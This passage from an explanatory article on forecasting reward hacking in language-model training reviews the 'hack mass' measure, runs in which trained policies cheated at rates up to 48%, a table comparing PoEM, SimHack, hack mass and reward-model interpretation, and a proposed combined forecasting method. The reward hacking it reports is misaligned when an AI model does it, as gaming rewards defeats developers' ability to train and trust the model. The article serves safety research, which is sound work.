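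The other misses show the limits of measuring hack mass only once, at the start. One way of choosing responses to check had a hack mass of −0.002, and cheating persisted in both runs. Another had −0.067, and cheating disappeared in one run but rose to 13.7% in the other. The size of the hack mass also predicted the outcome poorly. A rule designed to make the hack mass more negative did so throughout training, yet ended with 48% cheating, compared with 31% under the simpler rule it was meant to improve.

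Many of the 39 runs repeat the same few designs, so they amount to fewer than 39 independent tests. Li and colleagues also did not compare the hack mass with a simpler predictor, such as the share of cheats that the checks would catch.

### What reading the reward model could add

| Method | What it needs before training | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| PoEM | Policies trained from the same starting point on other rewards, and sample scores from the new reward | A policy that developers can sample from |
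| SimHack | Reference runs on the same problems, and a detector for a known exploit | When the exploit takes over |
| Hack mass | Scored responses from the starting policy, and a detector for a known exploit | Whether the exploit spreads or dies out |
| Reading the reward model | The reward model and some text to score | Attributes that raise or lower the score |

SimHack and the hack mass require someone to name the behavior first. With PoEM, developers could instead read the predicted policy's responses and notice a strange habit, but only one that the old policies had already begun to learn. Interpreting a reward model can suggest behaviors that nobody has named and no policy has shown, such as triple spacing, but it doesn't show which ones a policy will learn, how strongly or when.

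The two kinds of method could therefore be combined. Without training a policy, a developer could take candidate attributes from the reward model, have a language model label them in a few thousand of the starting policy's responses, and compute each attribute's covariance with the reward. This would remove candidates that the reward favors in isolation but that usually come with worse answers, and it would predict whether each remaining attribute becomes more or less common. None of the forecasting studies described here tried this.

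If an attribute is too rare to appear in the sample, the developer would have to estimate its starting rate another way, for example from the probability the policy assigns to text edited to include it.
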